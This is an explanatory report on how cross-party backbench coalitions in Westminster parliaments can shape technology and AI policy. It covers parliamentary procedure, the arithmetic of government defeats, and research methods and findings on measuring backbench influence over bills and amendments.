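# How much cross-party backbench coalitions change technology policy

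## What backbench members of parliament can do

In Westminster parliaments, such as those of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the government sits in the legislature and stays in office as long as it can win key votes there. Ministers and opposition spokespeople sit on the front benches, and all other members are backbenchers. Backbenchers from several parties form a cross-party coalition when they act together on one issue without an agreement between their party leaders.

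Cross-party backbench coalitions have pressed British governments on Chinese equipment in mobile networks, online safety, the use of copyrighted works to train AI models and, most recently, binding law for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Judging what they achieved requires some idea of what backbenchers can force a government to do, and a member acting alone can force very little.

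### Why the government usually wins

A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, the elected chamber. On 24 August 2026 Labour had 403 voting members against 236 others, a working majority of 167, according to *How big is the Labour government's majority?* by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The institute estimates that 83 Labour rebels could defeat the government if every non-Labour member voted with them. By its own figures it would take 84, because with 83 rebels the government would still win by 320 votes to 319.

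Many of the 403 Labour MPs are not free to rebel. Ministers and parliamentary private secretaries, the MPs who act as ministers' aides, must support the government or resign. There were 95 ministers and 61 aides in the Commons in July 2026, according to the Institute for Government's *Payroll vote*. That leaves about 247 other Labour MPs. To defeat the government in a vote, a coalition would need a third of them, plus every opposition and independent MP.

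Parties keep backbenchers in line through whips, members whose job is to get their colleagues to vote as the leader wants. The written instruction they send out is also called a "whip", and members must attend any vote it underlines three times. Those who defy a three-line whip may lose their chance of promotion or even their place in the parliamentary party. The Institute for Government's *Whips* gives the examples of 21 Conservatives who lost their place in September 2019, seven Labour members in July 2024 and four more a year later. The four were readmitted that November. Whips also pass backbenchers' complaints up to the leadership. The chief whip advises the cabinet on how likely a bill is to pass, so ministers may hear of a revolt well before any vote.

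Backbenchers also have limited parliamentary time. Under the current text of Standing Order 14, published by UK Parliament, "government business shall have precedence at every sitting", with exceptions. The *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024), a manual for civil servants from the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons, lists the exceptions. In each session, which usually lasts about a year, the opposition parties get 20 days, backbench debates get 35, and bills from members who are not ministers get 13 Fridays. The government also proposes the dates of those Fridays.

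MPs have occasionally taken control of the parliamentary timetable from the government. Lilly's *Who should control the parliamentary timetable?* described their attempts to suspend the standing order during the dispute over Brexit. They succeeded later in 2019 and passed two Acts to avoid or delay leaving the European Union without a deal. The government had no majority of its own, and the 21 Conservatives mentioned above lost the whip for helping.

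A minister who supports a campaign may still be unable to promise a bill. Departments bid for places in the government's legislative programme, and under the *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) a minister may not publicly commit to a bill in the coming session until a cabinet committee has agreed to include it. Before then, the standard wording is that the government will legislate "when parliamentary time allows". A campaign that obtains this wording has at best won agreement on the policy, without a guaranteed place for a bill.

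### The tools, roughly in order of force

Written questions are the most modest tool backbenchers have, but they require a minister to answer on the record, and the code of conduct for ministers requires the answer to be accurate. An MP can use one to find out how many officials are preparing an AI bill, but can't use it to make the minister introduce the bill. The Office of the Leader of the House of Commons asks departments to answer an ordinary question within five working days and counts the answer as late after ten. A department may refuse to answer if doing so would cost more than £850.

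An early day motion (EDM) is formally a motion for debate on a day that nobody has fixed, and it doesn't force anyone to act. Other members sign it to show support, but the House rarely debates one, as UK Parliament's *Early Day Motions* explains to new members. The signatures lapse when the session ends. Goodhind, in *MPs are Boycotting Early Day Motions*, counted 4,383 EDMs between December 2019 and June 2023, and quoted MPs who refuse on principle to sign any. Governments do look at them. A minister called them "barometers of opinion" in a 2012 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 6th February 2012*), and w4mp's *Campaigning*, a guide for MPs' staff, says whips use them to track what members think.

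Parliament's rules do not cover open letters, and the government need not reply to them. Their advantage is that anyone can sign, including former ministers, scientists and MPs who avoid EDMs.

The government does not have to reply to a report from an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal, registered group of members from both Houses with a shared interest. There were 543 APPGs on the register before Parliament was dissolved in May 2024, according to King's College London's *All Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) and researchers*. Many hold inquiries, often with money or staff from outside organisations. These inquiries have no official standing, and Lancaster University's *Work with All-Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs)* puts the word "inquiries" in quotation marks.

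APPGs and select committees both draw members from several parties and hold inquiries, but only a select committee is an official body of the House. It can summon witnesses and request documents, while an APPG can only invite people to appear. The government has to respond to a select committee's reports, normally within two months, but it doesn't have to respond to an APPG's, even if both make the same recommendations on AI. Ministers can reject the advice of either.

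A backbench debate requires a minister to attend and respond. Members apply to the Backbench Business Committee, which has allocated time for these debates since 2010. Some motions only note a subject, while others state a position on which the House can vote. Debates in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber, end without a vote. A motion that passes records the opinion of the House but does not change the law, and the government can leave its policy unchanged.

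The remaining tools are legislative. A private member's bill is a bill introduced by a member who is not a minister. The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes three ways to introduce one. One is the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a member ten minutes of prime time on a Tuesday or Wednesday to argue for a bill. An opponent may speak for as long, and the House may vote on whether to allow the bill to be introduced. If it is, it must wait for debate on a Friday, and there is rarely time to take it further. Another is a presentation bill, which is introduced without a speech.

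The ballot for private members' bills offers better odds. At the start of each session the Deputy Speaker draws 20 names from a bowl, and the members who come highest choose their Fridays first. A high place guarantees a debate but not a decision, because speeches have no time limit and one or two opponents can talk until 2.30 in the afternoon, when the debate stops and the bill has to wait for another Friday. Supporters can force a decision only if at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate, and most MPs are in their constituencies on Fridays. Bills that the House has not reached by 2.30 can go forward without debate, but a single objection stops them, and the objection often comes from the government. A bill that would cost public money also needs a money resolution, which only the government can propose, so ministers can stall the bill by not proposing one.

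PoliticsHome reports that generally only 3 to 6 per cent of private members' bills succeeded between 1997 and 2015. A bill that passes the Commons can still fail in the House of Lords, the second chamber. *The assisted dying bill* (England and Fox, 2025) explained how members of the Lords might block that bill after MPs had passed it. A sponsor may therefore do better to have the government adopt the idea. In June 2018, for example, the Conservative MP Christopher Chope stopped a bill against "upskirting", the practice of secretly photographing up a person's clothes, and ministers then adopted it as a government bill.

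An amendment to a government bill avoids most of these problems because the bill already has parliamentary time and majority support. Any member may table one. It can force a minister to defend the bill's wording, and can force a vote if the chair selects it and its sponsor presses it. The chair may refuse an amendment that is outside the bill's scope, arrives late or would wreck the bill, and must refuse one that would spend money without authority. Most successful amendments come from the government, according to the Institute for Government's *How are bills amended by parliament?*, but some of those are concessions to critics. Backbenchers often withdraw their own version once a minister assures them that a concession is coming. The minister can seldom finalise the concession on the spot, because any government amendment after introduction needs the cabinet committee's agreement.

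The last tool is voting against the whip. Only this can change a bill over the government's objection, and the possibility of it makes the government take the amendments more seriously. It also has the most serious consequences for the rebels. Even if they win, the government can try to reverse the change at a later stage or in the other House.

### One government bill, two Houses

By the time the government introduces a bill in the Commons, as it did with the Employment Rights Bill in October 2024, the department has agreed the policy with cabinet colleagues. A coalition that persuaded the minister in the months before may have got what it wanted without leaving any trace in the parliamentary record.

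First reading is a formality. At second reading, MPs debate the bill's principle, and the only amendment they can propose is one that rejects the whole bill, so a coalition can do little except show its size. The bill then goes to committee stage, usually in a Public Bill Committee, where a small group of MPs reflecting party strengths examines the text line by line. A coalition will seldom win a vote there, but it can get the minister's reasons on the record and begin to bargain.

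The coalition's main chance in the Commons is report stage, when the bill returns to the whole House and every MP can vote. That chance is narrow because the Speaker chooses which amendments the House considers, and a programme motion, the timetable that the government proposes after second reading, may allow only a few hours for all of them. Third reading normally follows straight afterwards.

The bill then goes to the Lords, whose members are called peers. Most peers are appointed for life, and no party has a majority. The stages have the same names as in the Commons, but amending a bill is easier because peers can debate every amendment, there is no programme motion, and the whips are weaker. Peers tend to argue in committee and vote at report stage. At third reading they may follow up on commitments the government made earlier.

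If the Lords has changed the bill, the Commons considers each change. MPs can accept it, alter it, reject it with a reason, or reject it and offer a substitute, called an "amendment in lieu". Peers then decide whether to insist. This exchange, known as ping-pong, continues until the two Houses agree on one text. If a coalition has members in both Houses, its peers can keep the issue open while its MPs press ministers for a substitute. The Employment Rights Bill went through several rounds. Mills & Reeve's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025) reports that on 5 November 2025 the Commons rejected the latest Lords amendments but made concessions, including one on protection from unfair dismissal, in the hope that peers would back down at their third attempt. The Institute for Government's *Key moments during Keir Starmer's premiership, July 2024–July 2026* (2026) lists the bill's Royal Assent, the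 monarch's formal approval that makes a bill an Act.

Peers generally give way after the first rejection, according to the Hansard Society's *Ping pong and packaging*. They do so because they know they are unelected. If each House insists on its position, the whole bill falls, as a bill on European elections did in the 1997–98 session. The government can then use the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 to pass the bill in the next session without the Lords' consent. Governments normally look for a compromise to avoid this delay, as the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary ping pong* explains. The Acts do not cover bills that began in the Lords, so a minister who starts a bill there cannot threaten to use them.

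Two further limits on the Lords protect the government. The Lords cannot amend bills on taxation, such as the annual Finance Bill. When the Commons rejects an amendment to another bill because of its cost, peers by convention do not send the same one back, though they may propose a different one. Under the Salisbury convention, peers do not vote down a government bill at second reading if it carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto.

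### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

Canada's House of Commons has a separate category for private members' business, listed in its *Precedence and Sequence of Business*. A draw decides whose item comes first. Canada's Senate, like the Lords, is appointed. Australia's House of Representatives gives backbenchers' bills and motions time on Mondays, but members outside the government have more leverage in the elected Senate, where governments seldom have a majority. New Zealand's single chamber holds a ballot for members' bills. All three parliaments also have informal cross-party groups, which cannot make law.

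### Five levels of effect

A coalition may claim success for anything from a newspaper story to a change in how companies behave. This report sorts such claims into five levels of effect. The examples use an imaginary coalition that objects to facial recognition cameras in shops.

- Attention: other members, ministers or the press take up the subject. Eighty MPs sign a letter about the cameras, and the evening news reports it.
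- Ministerial promise: a minister undertakes to do something that leaves policy as it is for now. The minister tells MPs that officials will review the cameras by July.
- Concession: under pressure, the government changes its own position, by an amendment or a firm commitment. It amends its policing bill so that shops with cameras must put up a notice.
- Enacted text: the words are in the Act. The duty to put up a notice becomes section 41.
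- Effect in practice: people or companies act differently. Two years later most shops with cameras have notices, and some have removed the cameras.

These do not have to happen in order. A government defeat in the Lords can add words to a bill before the government has conceded anything, and the Commons can remove them a week later. Section 41 might also go unused for years, because many Acts let a minister decide when a section comes into force.

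## Why a coalition might move a government, and how influence is measured

The simplest reason for ministers to listen to a coalition is that it might defeat them. The chance of defeat depends on how many of the coalition's members sit on the government's side.

### The arithmetic of a revolt

If the government has G voting members in the Commons and everyone else has O, its majority is W = G − O. When r government members vote with a united opposition, the government has G − r votes against O + r, so it loses if 2r > W, meaning the rebels number more than half the majority. Abstaining removes a vote from the government without adding one to the other side, so a revolt by abstention alone needs more than W members. With r rebels and a abstainers, the government loses if 2r + a > W.

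In an invented parliament with 340 government members and 300 others, the government has a majority of 40. If 20 government members rebel by voting against it, the result is a tie at 320 votes each. If 21 rebel, the government loses by 321 to 319. If members only abstain, defeating the government takes 41 abstainers. A mix of 10 rebels and 21 abstainers would also defeat it, by 310 to 309. Defeating the present British government would take 84 rebels, or 168 members if they only abstained.

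In the invented parliament, one letter might have 120 signatures, 110 from the opposition and ten from the government side, while another has only 25, all from the government side. If the signatories vote as they signed, the government wins by 20 votes in the first case and loses by ten in the second. The 110 opposition names make no difference because the formula already counts every opposition member as a vote against the government. The MPs who have signed statements on AI can be sorted into government and opposition in the same way.

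Opposition signatures do matter when the opposition is not united. If 60 of its members stay away, the government's majority rises to 100 and the coalition needs 51 rebels. If those 60 vote with the government, the coalition needs 81. On a technical subject, the main opposition party may well agree with ministers or have no view. Signatures from its members are then some evidence that they would turn up and vote with the coalition.

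If influence depends on votes, ministers should respond more to dissent on their own side than to a coalition's total size. For *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, Russell, Gover and colleagues interviewed more than 120 people involved with 12 government bills. A former minister told them "you'd be barmy" not to listen to your own backbenchers, but that you can "just plough on" when the opposition objects. The paper also cites earlier statistical work by Russell, which found that governments were more responsive to defeats in the Lords when some of their own members had voted against them.

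### Conceding before the vote

Governments rarely wait for a vote to find out whether they have a majority. In June 2025, 126 Labour MPs signed an amendment to reject the government's welfare bill at second reading. The New Statesman (2025) reported that they made up nearly a third of the parliamentary party, easily enough to defeat the government. Ministers soon offered concessions. According to PoliticsHome's *How Downing Street Sleepwalked Into Welfare Bill Crisis*, they would exempt people already receiving disability benefits from the main changes, bring forward a review of the personal independence payment (PIP, a disability benefit), and raise the health element of another benefit.

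About 50 rebels were still thought to be holding out when, hours before the vote, the disability minister Stephen Timms told MPs that the new limits on PIP would wait for the review instead of starting in November 2026 (*How every MP voted on Labour's welfare bill*, 2025). The government won, so a count of its defeats would miss these concessions. The first round alone was expected to cost £2.5bn by 2030, according to figures the minister Liz Kendall gave MPs (Maddox, *Starmer is likely to scrape through the welfare bill vote*).

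When a government changes its plans before a vote because it expects trouble, political scientists call this anticipated reaction. Russell (2015) argues in *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament* that rebellions produce retreats as well as defeats, and that the retreats are often more important. A government may withdraw a bill, as the Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition did with its plan to reform the Lords. It may also amend the bill or, as Labour did on smoking in public places, allow a free vote, in which the whips give no instructions.

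On this theory, fewer defeats can even mean more influence. After an initial surge, Lords defeats became less common in the years up to 2010, and Russell thinks this was almost certainly because ministers had learned what peers would accept. Defeats would also have fallen if peers had become more timid, so her explanation has to rest on other evidence, such as interviews.

Governments make much of their adjustment to a bill before it is public. Departments have to write a "handling strategy" for each bill, and under government guidance they should plan "possible concessions and fallback positions" (Russell and Gover 2017, *Legislation at Westminster*). A concession that looks like a defeat for the government in committee may therefore be one the department had prepared in advance.

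Backbenchers can also push a government into legislating. Russell and Gover give the example of corporate manslaughter law, which Labour backbenchers kept on the agenda for years with early day motions and private members' bills. A source close to Tony Blair told them that Blair didn't want the legislation, but the government introduced it, partly to placate its own MPs.

Anticipated reaction is hard to test because it can explain almost any outcome. A government that changes a bill can be said to have anticipated a revolt, and one that changes nothing can be said to have taken members' views into account when it wrote the bill. Russell and Gover think ministers often absorb what parliament will tolerate without making a conscious decision, which would leave researchers even less evidence to find. Researchers can test the claim when they have an earlier version of the plan, such as a consultation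 paper or a draft bill, to compare with what the government introduced.

### Information and help

A coalition may also be useful to its members when it threatens nobody. *Bridging the Information Gap* (Ringe, Victor and Carman, 2013) studies voluntary groups of legislators with a shared interest, which it calls "legislative member organizations". American congressional caucuses are one example, and the European Parliament has similar bodies called intergroups. Britain's all-party groups also fit the category. In the book's account, these bodies are valuable because members meet colleagues from other parties and committees and pick up information they would otherwise struggle to get. Joining takes little effort, and nobody punishes a member who never attends. Outside organisations provide much of the information, because a caucus gives them access to many legislators at once.

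If the theory is right, members who belong to the same groups should agree more often. *Multiplex Legislative Networks and the Power of Caucuses to Alleviate Partisan Polarization* (Victor, Haptonstahl and Ringe, 2013) tested this on pairs of members of Congress between 1993 and 2010, controlling for party, ideology, shared committees and the pair's agreement rate in the previous Congress. Each additional shared caucus was associated with about three more agreements per 1,000 votes, compared with about 41 more for being in the same party.

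That is a small effect, and the caucuses may not cause it, since members who are already moving closer together may join the same ones. Shared membership is also a poor measure of contact. In *Legislative Networks*, Ringe, Victor and Cho (2016) warn that two legislators may sit on the same committee without ever speaking to each other. Two of the three asked congressional offices directly about their ties and received no replies.

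*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbying is mostly free help for legislators. Legislators care about many issues but have too little time and too few staff to work on them all. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues, so they can provide research, drafting and news of what other members are planning. This theory offers an explanation for why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. Older theories, which treated lobbying as a trade, such as campaign money for votes, or as an attempt to persuade, do not explain this.

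Suppose an MP's office has ten hours a week for policy work and spends four of them on AI. A campaign group then gives it AI research that would have taken the office five hours. If the office keeps dividing its effort in the same proportions, it now does six hours' worth of work on AI and nine on other things. Work on AI rises by only two hours, because the office moves three of its own hours from AI to other things. In an office that spent eight of its ten hours on AI, the same research would have raised work on AI by four hours. This is why the theory predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most.

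The group can do better by making its help depend on the MP's own effort, for example by offering to write an amendment if the MP's staff will work on it and find supporters. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. Each hour the office works on AI achieves more than it would without the help, so the office has a reason to take time away from other issues.

Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that lobbying makes allies more active without changing anyone's position, and that groups with no money for election campaigns will still get access to legislators if their research is good. An all-party group with a well-funded secretariat could therefore generate many more questions, speeches and amendments on AI without gaining any votes. Hall and Deardorff wrote about the US Congress, where a determined legislator has more chance of getting text into law than a backbencher does at Westminster.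 There, a minister has to act on the extra activity for it to change policy.

### What a signature tells a minister

A minister who receives a list of names has to guess how many of the signatories mean it. In signalling theory, an action reveals more about someone's commitment when an uncommitted person would have more to lose by taking it. Backbenchers risk almost nothing by signing a general letter. Signing an amendment to kill their own government's bill is riskier, and voting for it against a three-line whip is riskier still.

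Glinitzer, Vivyan and Wagner, in *Costly signals*, tested the idea on voters in Britain, Germany and Austria, using experiments in which people judged invented politicians. Dissent improved voters' opinion of a politician more in systems where dissenters stood to lose more. The type of dissent matters too. *Costly signals* notes that parties may punish a vote against the party more than criticism in the media. Ministers have good reason to judge their backbenchers in a similar way. But if voters reward rebels, rebelling harms an MP less than it appears to, and some MPs may vote against the whip mainly to improve their reputation at home.

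Even MPs who take a risk by signing may back down if the government makes concessions. The welfare amendment had 126 Labour names, but only about 50 rebels seemed to be left after the first concessions. Many of the others had got part of what they asked for, so they may not have been bluffing when they signed.

A campaign can also weaken the signal by making it too easy to send. Hall and Miler, writing about American legislators who intervene with government agencies, argue that these interventions get attention because they take effort, and that lobbyists supply some of that effort. These two claims are in tension. If an organisation drafts the letter, collects the names and writes the press release, the MP has done very little, and an official who knows this will discount the letter.

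Opposition parties table many amendments to embarrass the government or extract an explanation, and ministers know it. A Conservative who had been on the Lords front bench while Labour was in office told Russell and colleagues that "the real trick was to have four names" on an amendment, one from each of the three main parties and one from the independent Crossbenchers. So opposition names can help a coalition even where they don't change the voting arithmetic, by showing that the proposal is serious and might win in the Lords.

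### Ways of measuring influence

A coalition has influence if its wishes help cause the outcome. It is fairly easy to show that a coalition got what it wanted, but much harder to show that this happened because it asked. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews three common methods for measuring the influence of lobby groups, and the difficulties are the same for backbenchers.

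One method compares the outcome with what each side said it wanted. For example, positions on AI regulation could be placed on a scale from 0, no law, to 10, a full licensing system. If a campaign wants 10, the government first proposes 4 and the Act ends up at 6, the outcome has moved two points towards the campaign. Researchers can repeat this for many issues, and the method picks up influence exerted in private. But it cannot show who caused the movement. It can also miss a successful defence. If the proposal slips from 4 to 3 while industry is pushing for 0, the campaign appears to have lost, though it may have prevented a larger drop.

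Measured success also depends on the starting point. Measuring from 0, where the law would have stayed without any decision, shows a bigger success than measuring from the government's first proposal. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that estimates of success depend on whether researchers account for this no-change outcome.

Researchers can also ask the people involved who had influence. This is quick and may reveal private conversations, but it measures reputation for influence rather than influence itself. Dür and De Bièvre found in their work on European trade policy that campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the campaign groups.

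Researchers can trace influence on bills by comparing amendments. Russell and colleagues linked each of 4,361 amendments to the 12 bills they studied with any others that had a similar effect at earlier or later stages. This produced 2,050 "strands", the longest running through 13 stages. A typical successful strand begins with an amendment that its sponsor withdraws in response to a minister's promise and ends with a government amendment that does much the same thing, so someone who looked only at the votes would credit the minister with the change.

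Matching misses changes made before the bill is published, and the two matched texts may both come from the same charity's briefing. One concession can also meet many demands. When the government deleted a list of 150 bodies that it might have abolished under the Public Bodies Bill, it settled 70 separate strands, which could be miscounted as 70 victories.

Process tracing follows a single case step by step, from the coalition's demand through its meetings with ministers to the decision, and checks whether the documents and testimony fit that explanation better than others. It needs good records and a standard for what counts as a large effect. Dür describes a study of an oil shipping forum that helped to stop the European Union from setting up a compensation fund for oil spills. The study rated the forum as not particularly influential because its success concerned only technical questions.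 Dür replies that a group that gets what it wanted should count as highly influential.

He expects process tracing to miss some influence, because a gap in the records looks like an absence of pressure, and he expects comparisons of what actors wanted with what happened to overstate it. He advises using both methods, but if they disagree, the researcher still has to decide which to believe.

Lotteries offer a cleaner comparison where they exist. In the ballot for private members' bills, chance alone decides which entrants win, so if the winners' causes later do better, winning is the likely reason. But the ballot allocates parliamentary time, and winners can choose their subject after the draw. The comparison therefore measures the effect of getting a slot for a bill, rather than the effect of a coalition. No parliament assigns coalitions to issues at random.

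### How the record misleads

Members prefer to join campaigns that have a chance, so coalitions tend to form on issues where the government is already inclined to act. Suppose a government faces 100 issues and has privately decided to legislate on 30. Coalitions form on 20 of those 30 and on ten of the other 70, and have no effect. Two-thirds of the issues with a coalition still end in a law, compared with one in seven of the rest, so comparing the two rates would overstate the coalitions' influence. The comparison can also understate their influence if members organise mainly where ministers are most stubborn.

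The people who know most about a case usually have an interest in how it is told. A campaign wants its donors and supporters to believe that it caused the change. Ministers want to appear to have been persuaded by the evidence, and may fear that admitting to pressure will invite more of it. Dür adds that some groups play down their success to avoid provoking their opponents into organising.

Failures are harder to find than successes. A withdrawn amendment stays in the official record, but few people write about a letter that changed nothing. Successes achieved privately before a bill is published also go unnoticed. Collecting more case histories does not solve this, because researchers are drawn to the most publicized conflicts. A better method is to start with a full list, such as every bill in a session or every motion on a subject, and then check what happened to each.

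### Testing a single case

Timing can rule out a coalition as the cause of a policy more easily than it can prove the coalition's influence. If the department had settled the policy before the coalition asked for it, the coalition didn't cause it, although it may have helped to keep it in place. The timing fits well in the welfare case, where the bill set a date of November 2026 and the minister abandoned that date on the day of the vote, while rebels were still holding out.

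Shared wording is better evidence of influence when it is unusual. A coalition and a government could both call for "safe and responsible AI" without either influencing the other. If a government amendment contains the same odd definition or exact threshold as a coalition's proposal, coincidence is much less likely, though both may have copied it from another source.

Ministers' stated reasons are some evidence, especially when they are awkward for the minister to give. Timms told MPs that members "across the House" had raised concerns about the order of events, which comes close to admitting pressure. Private emails and minutes are more useful than speeches because the people writing them had less reason to try to impress an audience.

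Rival explanations need the same scrutiny as the favoured one. Public opinion, a court ruling, a scandal, a change of minister or a foreign government's actions may explain a decision just as well. For example, Britain turned against Huawei in July 2020, four months after a backbench revolt, but American sanctions may explain that decision as well as the revolt does. A rival explanation should also imply different evidence from the favoured one. If sanctions were the cause, the policy should have changed soon after them, and the official advice should discuss chip supplies.

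The hardest thing to judge is what would have happened without the coalition. Earlier drafts and the government's behaviour on similar questions where no coalition formed can help. Often the change would have come anyway, but a year later or in a weaker form. The coalition still had influence in such cases, but an estimate of that influence should count only the year gained or the words added.

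## What studies of bills and amendments show

Members who are not ministers rarely get their own words into law. Russell and colleagues studied 12 government bills, seven from Labour's 2005–10 parliament and five from the first two years of the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition that followed. Ministers proposed 886 of the 4,361 amendments, and 839 of those (95 per cent) passed. Other members proposed the remaining 3,475, of which 125 passed, all but four of them in the Lords. Only 26 of the 125 survived later stages, less than 1 per cent of the amendments these members had proposed.

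Much of what members achieve becomes law through amendments that ministers propose. *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* (Russell, Gover and Wollter, 2016), an earlier article on the same bills, found that 69 per cent of government amendments had little policy substance, because they only clarified the text or followed from other changes. Of the rest, 60 per cent, or roughly 160 amendments, came after pressure from members outside the government. That is about six times the 26 amendments that members got through themselves.

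The results are similar for strands of linked amendments. Ministers began 186 of the 2,050 strands. Among the rest, 107 of the 1,059 under Labour contributed to a change in the bill (10 per cent), as did 187 of the 805 under the next government (23 per cent). The second figure overstates members' influence, because the deleted list in the Public Bodies Bill accounts for 70 of the 187. Without those 70, the rate is 16 per cent.

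### Following one amendment

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Bill, which went through parliament between 2005 and 2007, made organisations criminally liable when gross management failures killed someone. The government did not want it to cover deaths in police or prison custody. Two Labour select committee chairs proposed in the Commons that it should, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights also helped prompt the amendments. In the Lords, David Ramsbotham, an independent peer and former chief inspector of prisons, took up the cause and led an alliance with the opposition parties. Peers insisted on their changes through four rounds of exchanges with the Commons, and the government gave way on custody.

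Each step left an amendment with a date and a list of sponsors, so a researcher can trace the first proposal to the final text. Dividing the credit is harder. Russell and colleagues sort strands in their main table by who proposed the first amendment, which here credits the Labour MPs but not the peers whose votes made the government change its position.

The study also misses some successes because it measures concessions and enacted text but mostly leaves out ministerial promises. A minister may satisfy a member by promising new guidance or more money, or by stating in the chamber what a clause means, which British courts can take into account. Because the bill stays the same, the study counts the strand as a failure.

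This method may also overcount influence. It counts a government amendment that resembles an earlier proposal as a response to that proposal, even if the department would have made the change anyway. It also counts fallback concessions that a department had prepared in advance. Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber?*, found that departments sometimes save these concessions for the Lords and refuse them when MPs ask, which frustrates the MPs.

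### Cross-party amendments

Proposals with cross-party support were more likely to contribute to a change than those from a single party. Russell and colleagues called a strand cross-party if members of different parties, or party members and independents, signed the same amendment or closely related ones at any stage. About a quarter of the strands that ministers did not begin were cross-party. Under Labour, 20 per cent of cross-party strands contributed to a change, compared with 7 per cent of single-party strands. Under the next government, the figures were 33 and 20 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

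Many of these alliances were not backbench coalitions. In 2005–10, 133 strands began with joint sponsorship. The Conservative and Liberal Democrat front benches jointly sponsored 72 of them, and eight of those (11 per cent) contributed to a change. Other mixed groups, which come closer to a backbench coalition, sponsored the remaining 61, and 11 of those (18 per cent) contributed to a change. In 2010–12 the figure for mixed groups rose to 38 out of 113 (34 per cent), but most of these paired Labour with independent peers.

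The higher rates also do not prove that the extra names made the difference. Many opposition amendments are not meant to change the bill. Some only advertise the party's own policy or move a debate to a better time of day, so their sponsors have little reason to look for partners. For example, all the cross-party strands under Labour might have been serious attempts to change the bill, compared with only 35 per cent of the single-party ones. If serious attempts succeeded 20 per cent of the time regardless of who signed them, the single-party rate would be 7 per cent, as the study found. The 35 per cent is invented, but it is plausible because Russell and colleagues think the great majority of opposition frontbench amendments were not meant to change the bill.

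Where the successes happened is better evidence that alliances matter. Opposition front benches acting alone began 139 strands that contributed to a change. Only 20 of these ended in the Commons without involvement by government backbenchers, while 105 involved the Lords, where the opposition could find the votes to win. Cross-party support was also most common where members pursued a proposal in both Houses. Half of those strands had it, compared with 12 per cent of the strands that stayed in the Commons.

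Government backbenchers began only 186 strands on their own, and about a quarter of these contributed to a change. Under Labour, their success rate did not differ significantly from the opposition's. These figures would miss much of their influence, because ministers can anticipate their objections and adjust bills in advance.

Select committees also usually needed members to table amendments in support of their recommendations. The researchers traced government amendments in 47 strands to select committee recommendations. In 34 of these, at least one member had tabled an amendment to press the committee's case, while in the other 13 ministers acted without one. A coalition that gets a select committee to endorse its idea will therefore probably need to table an amendment too.

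### How many Lords defeats survive

Russell reports the outcomes of 274 government defeats in the Lords between 1999 and 2006, counting repeated defeats on the same point once. The Commons rejected the Lords' position outright in 42 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent the government made very minor concessions, and in 40 per cent, or 110 cases, it wholly or substantially accepted what the Lords wanted. Peers were more likely to win on major questions than on minor ones. For example, they repeatedly blocked a new offence of religious hatred, and MPs then defeated the government when it tried to overturn one of the Lords' amendments.

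*The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (Russell and Sciara, 2008) is the source of these figures and also examines what makes a defeat last. The size of the majority against the government made no significant difference. Russell later found that rebels from the government's own side did matter, so a coalition in the Lords probably gains more by winning over a few government peers than by adding to a majority it already has.

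The people involved may disagree about what counts as "substantially accepted". The government was defeated 65 times in the Lords in the two sessions from 1997 to 1999, and a peer asked how many of those defeats the Commons had accepted, reversed or settled by compromise. Lord Carter, the government's chief whip in the Lords, replied that he could not completely separate the three outcomes. According to UK Parliament's record of his answer, where the Commons had offered an amendment in lieu, it was "a matter of interpretation" whether that was acceptance or compromise.

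The number of government defeats is a poor measure of influence unless one also knows what happened next. The Labour government of 1974–79 lost 343 votes in the Lords, but peers insisted on their amendments to only four bills. Between 2001 and 2005 the government lost fewer votes, 245, but peers insisted on their amendments to 17 bills.

Defeats have since become more frequent. *Ping Pong* (Rodgers) counts 114 in the 2019–21 session, and the next session set a record of 128. *Examining last session's record-breaking number of government defeats* (Anderson, 2022) attributes the record to a controversial legislative programme and a government that sometimes refused to compromise where earlier ones would have. If he is right, some of the extra defeats were a sign that peers had less influence, because they had to vote for changes they would once have negotiated. Labour lost 55 of the 119 Lords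 votes held between the July 2024 election and May 2025 (Neilan, 2025, *Labour move to foil Lords defeats*). None of these newer counts tracks whether the changes survived in the final Act, so they can't be compared with the 40 per cent.

Results varied widely between two bills from the 2024 parliament. On the Employment Rights Bill, the government dropped its election pledge to protect employees against unfair dismissal from their first day. Nation.Cymru reported that the government accepted the six-month qualifying period peers had demanded, but also added a late measure to remove the cap on compensation. On the bill to remove the last hereditary peers, the Commons rejected all four Lords amendments in one day, the first by 336 votes to 77, according to the Labour MP Vaz (2025) in *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill*.

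### Private members' bills by route

All these figures concern government bills. If no government bill is suitable, a coalition needs a bill of its own, and the bill's chances depend mostly on how a member introduces it. The table totals figures for 11 sessions between 2010 and 2024 from the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*.

| Route | Bills introduced | Became law | Success rate |
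|---|---|---|---|
| Commons ballot | 220 | 83 | 38% |
| Presentation | 971 | 17 | 1.8% |
| House of Lords | 523 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Ten Minute Rule | 806 | 5 | 0.6% |
| All routes | 2,520 | 110 | 4.4% |

Even the success of ballot bills varied widely, with 16 of the 20 becoming law in 2022–23 and only four in the following session. The overall success rate is low partly because members introduce so many bills they don't expect to pass. According to the Institute for Government, members of the Commons introduced 0.6 bills per sitting day in 1997–98 and 1.7 in 2023–24, while the number of Fridays set aside for debating them stayed much the same.

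Most bills fail because they run out of time, without being voted down. By the institute's count, only 698 of the bills introduced between 2010 and 2024 had a second reading debate scheduled. More than half of the bills that passed second reading and got a committee date in their first House became law. In the 2019–24 parliament, MPs voted on the second reading of just one private member's bill, on hunting trophies.

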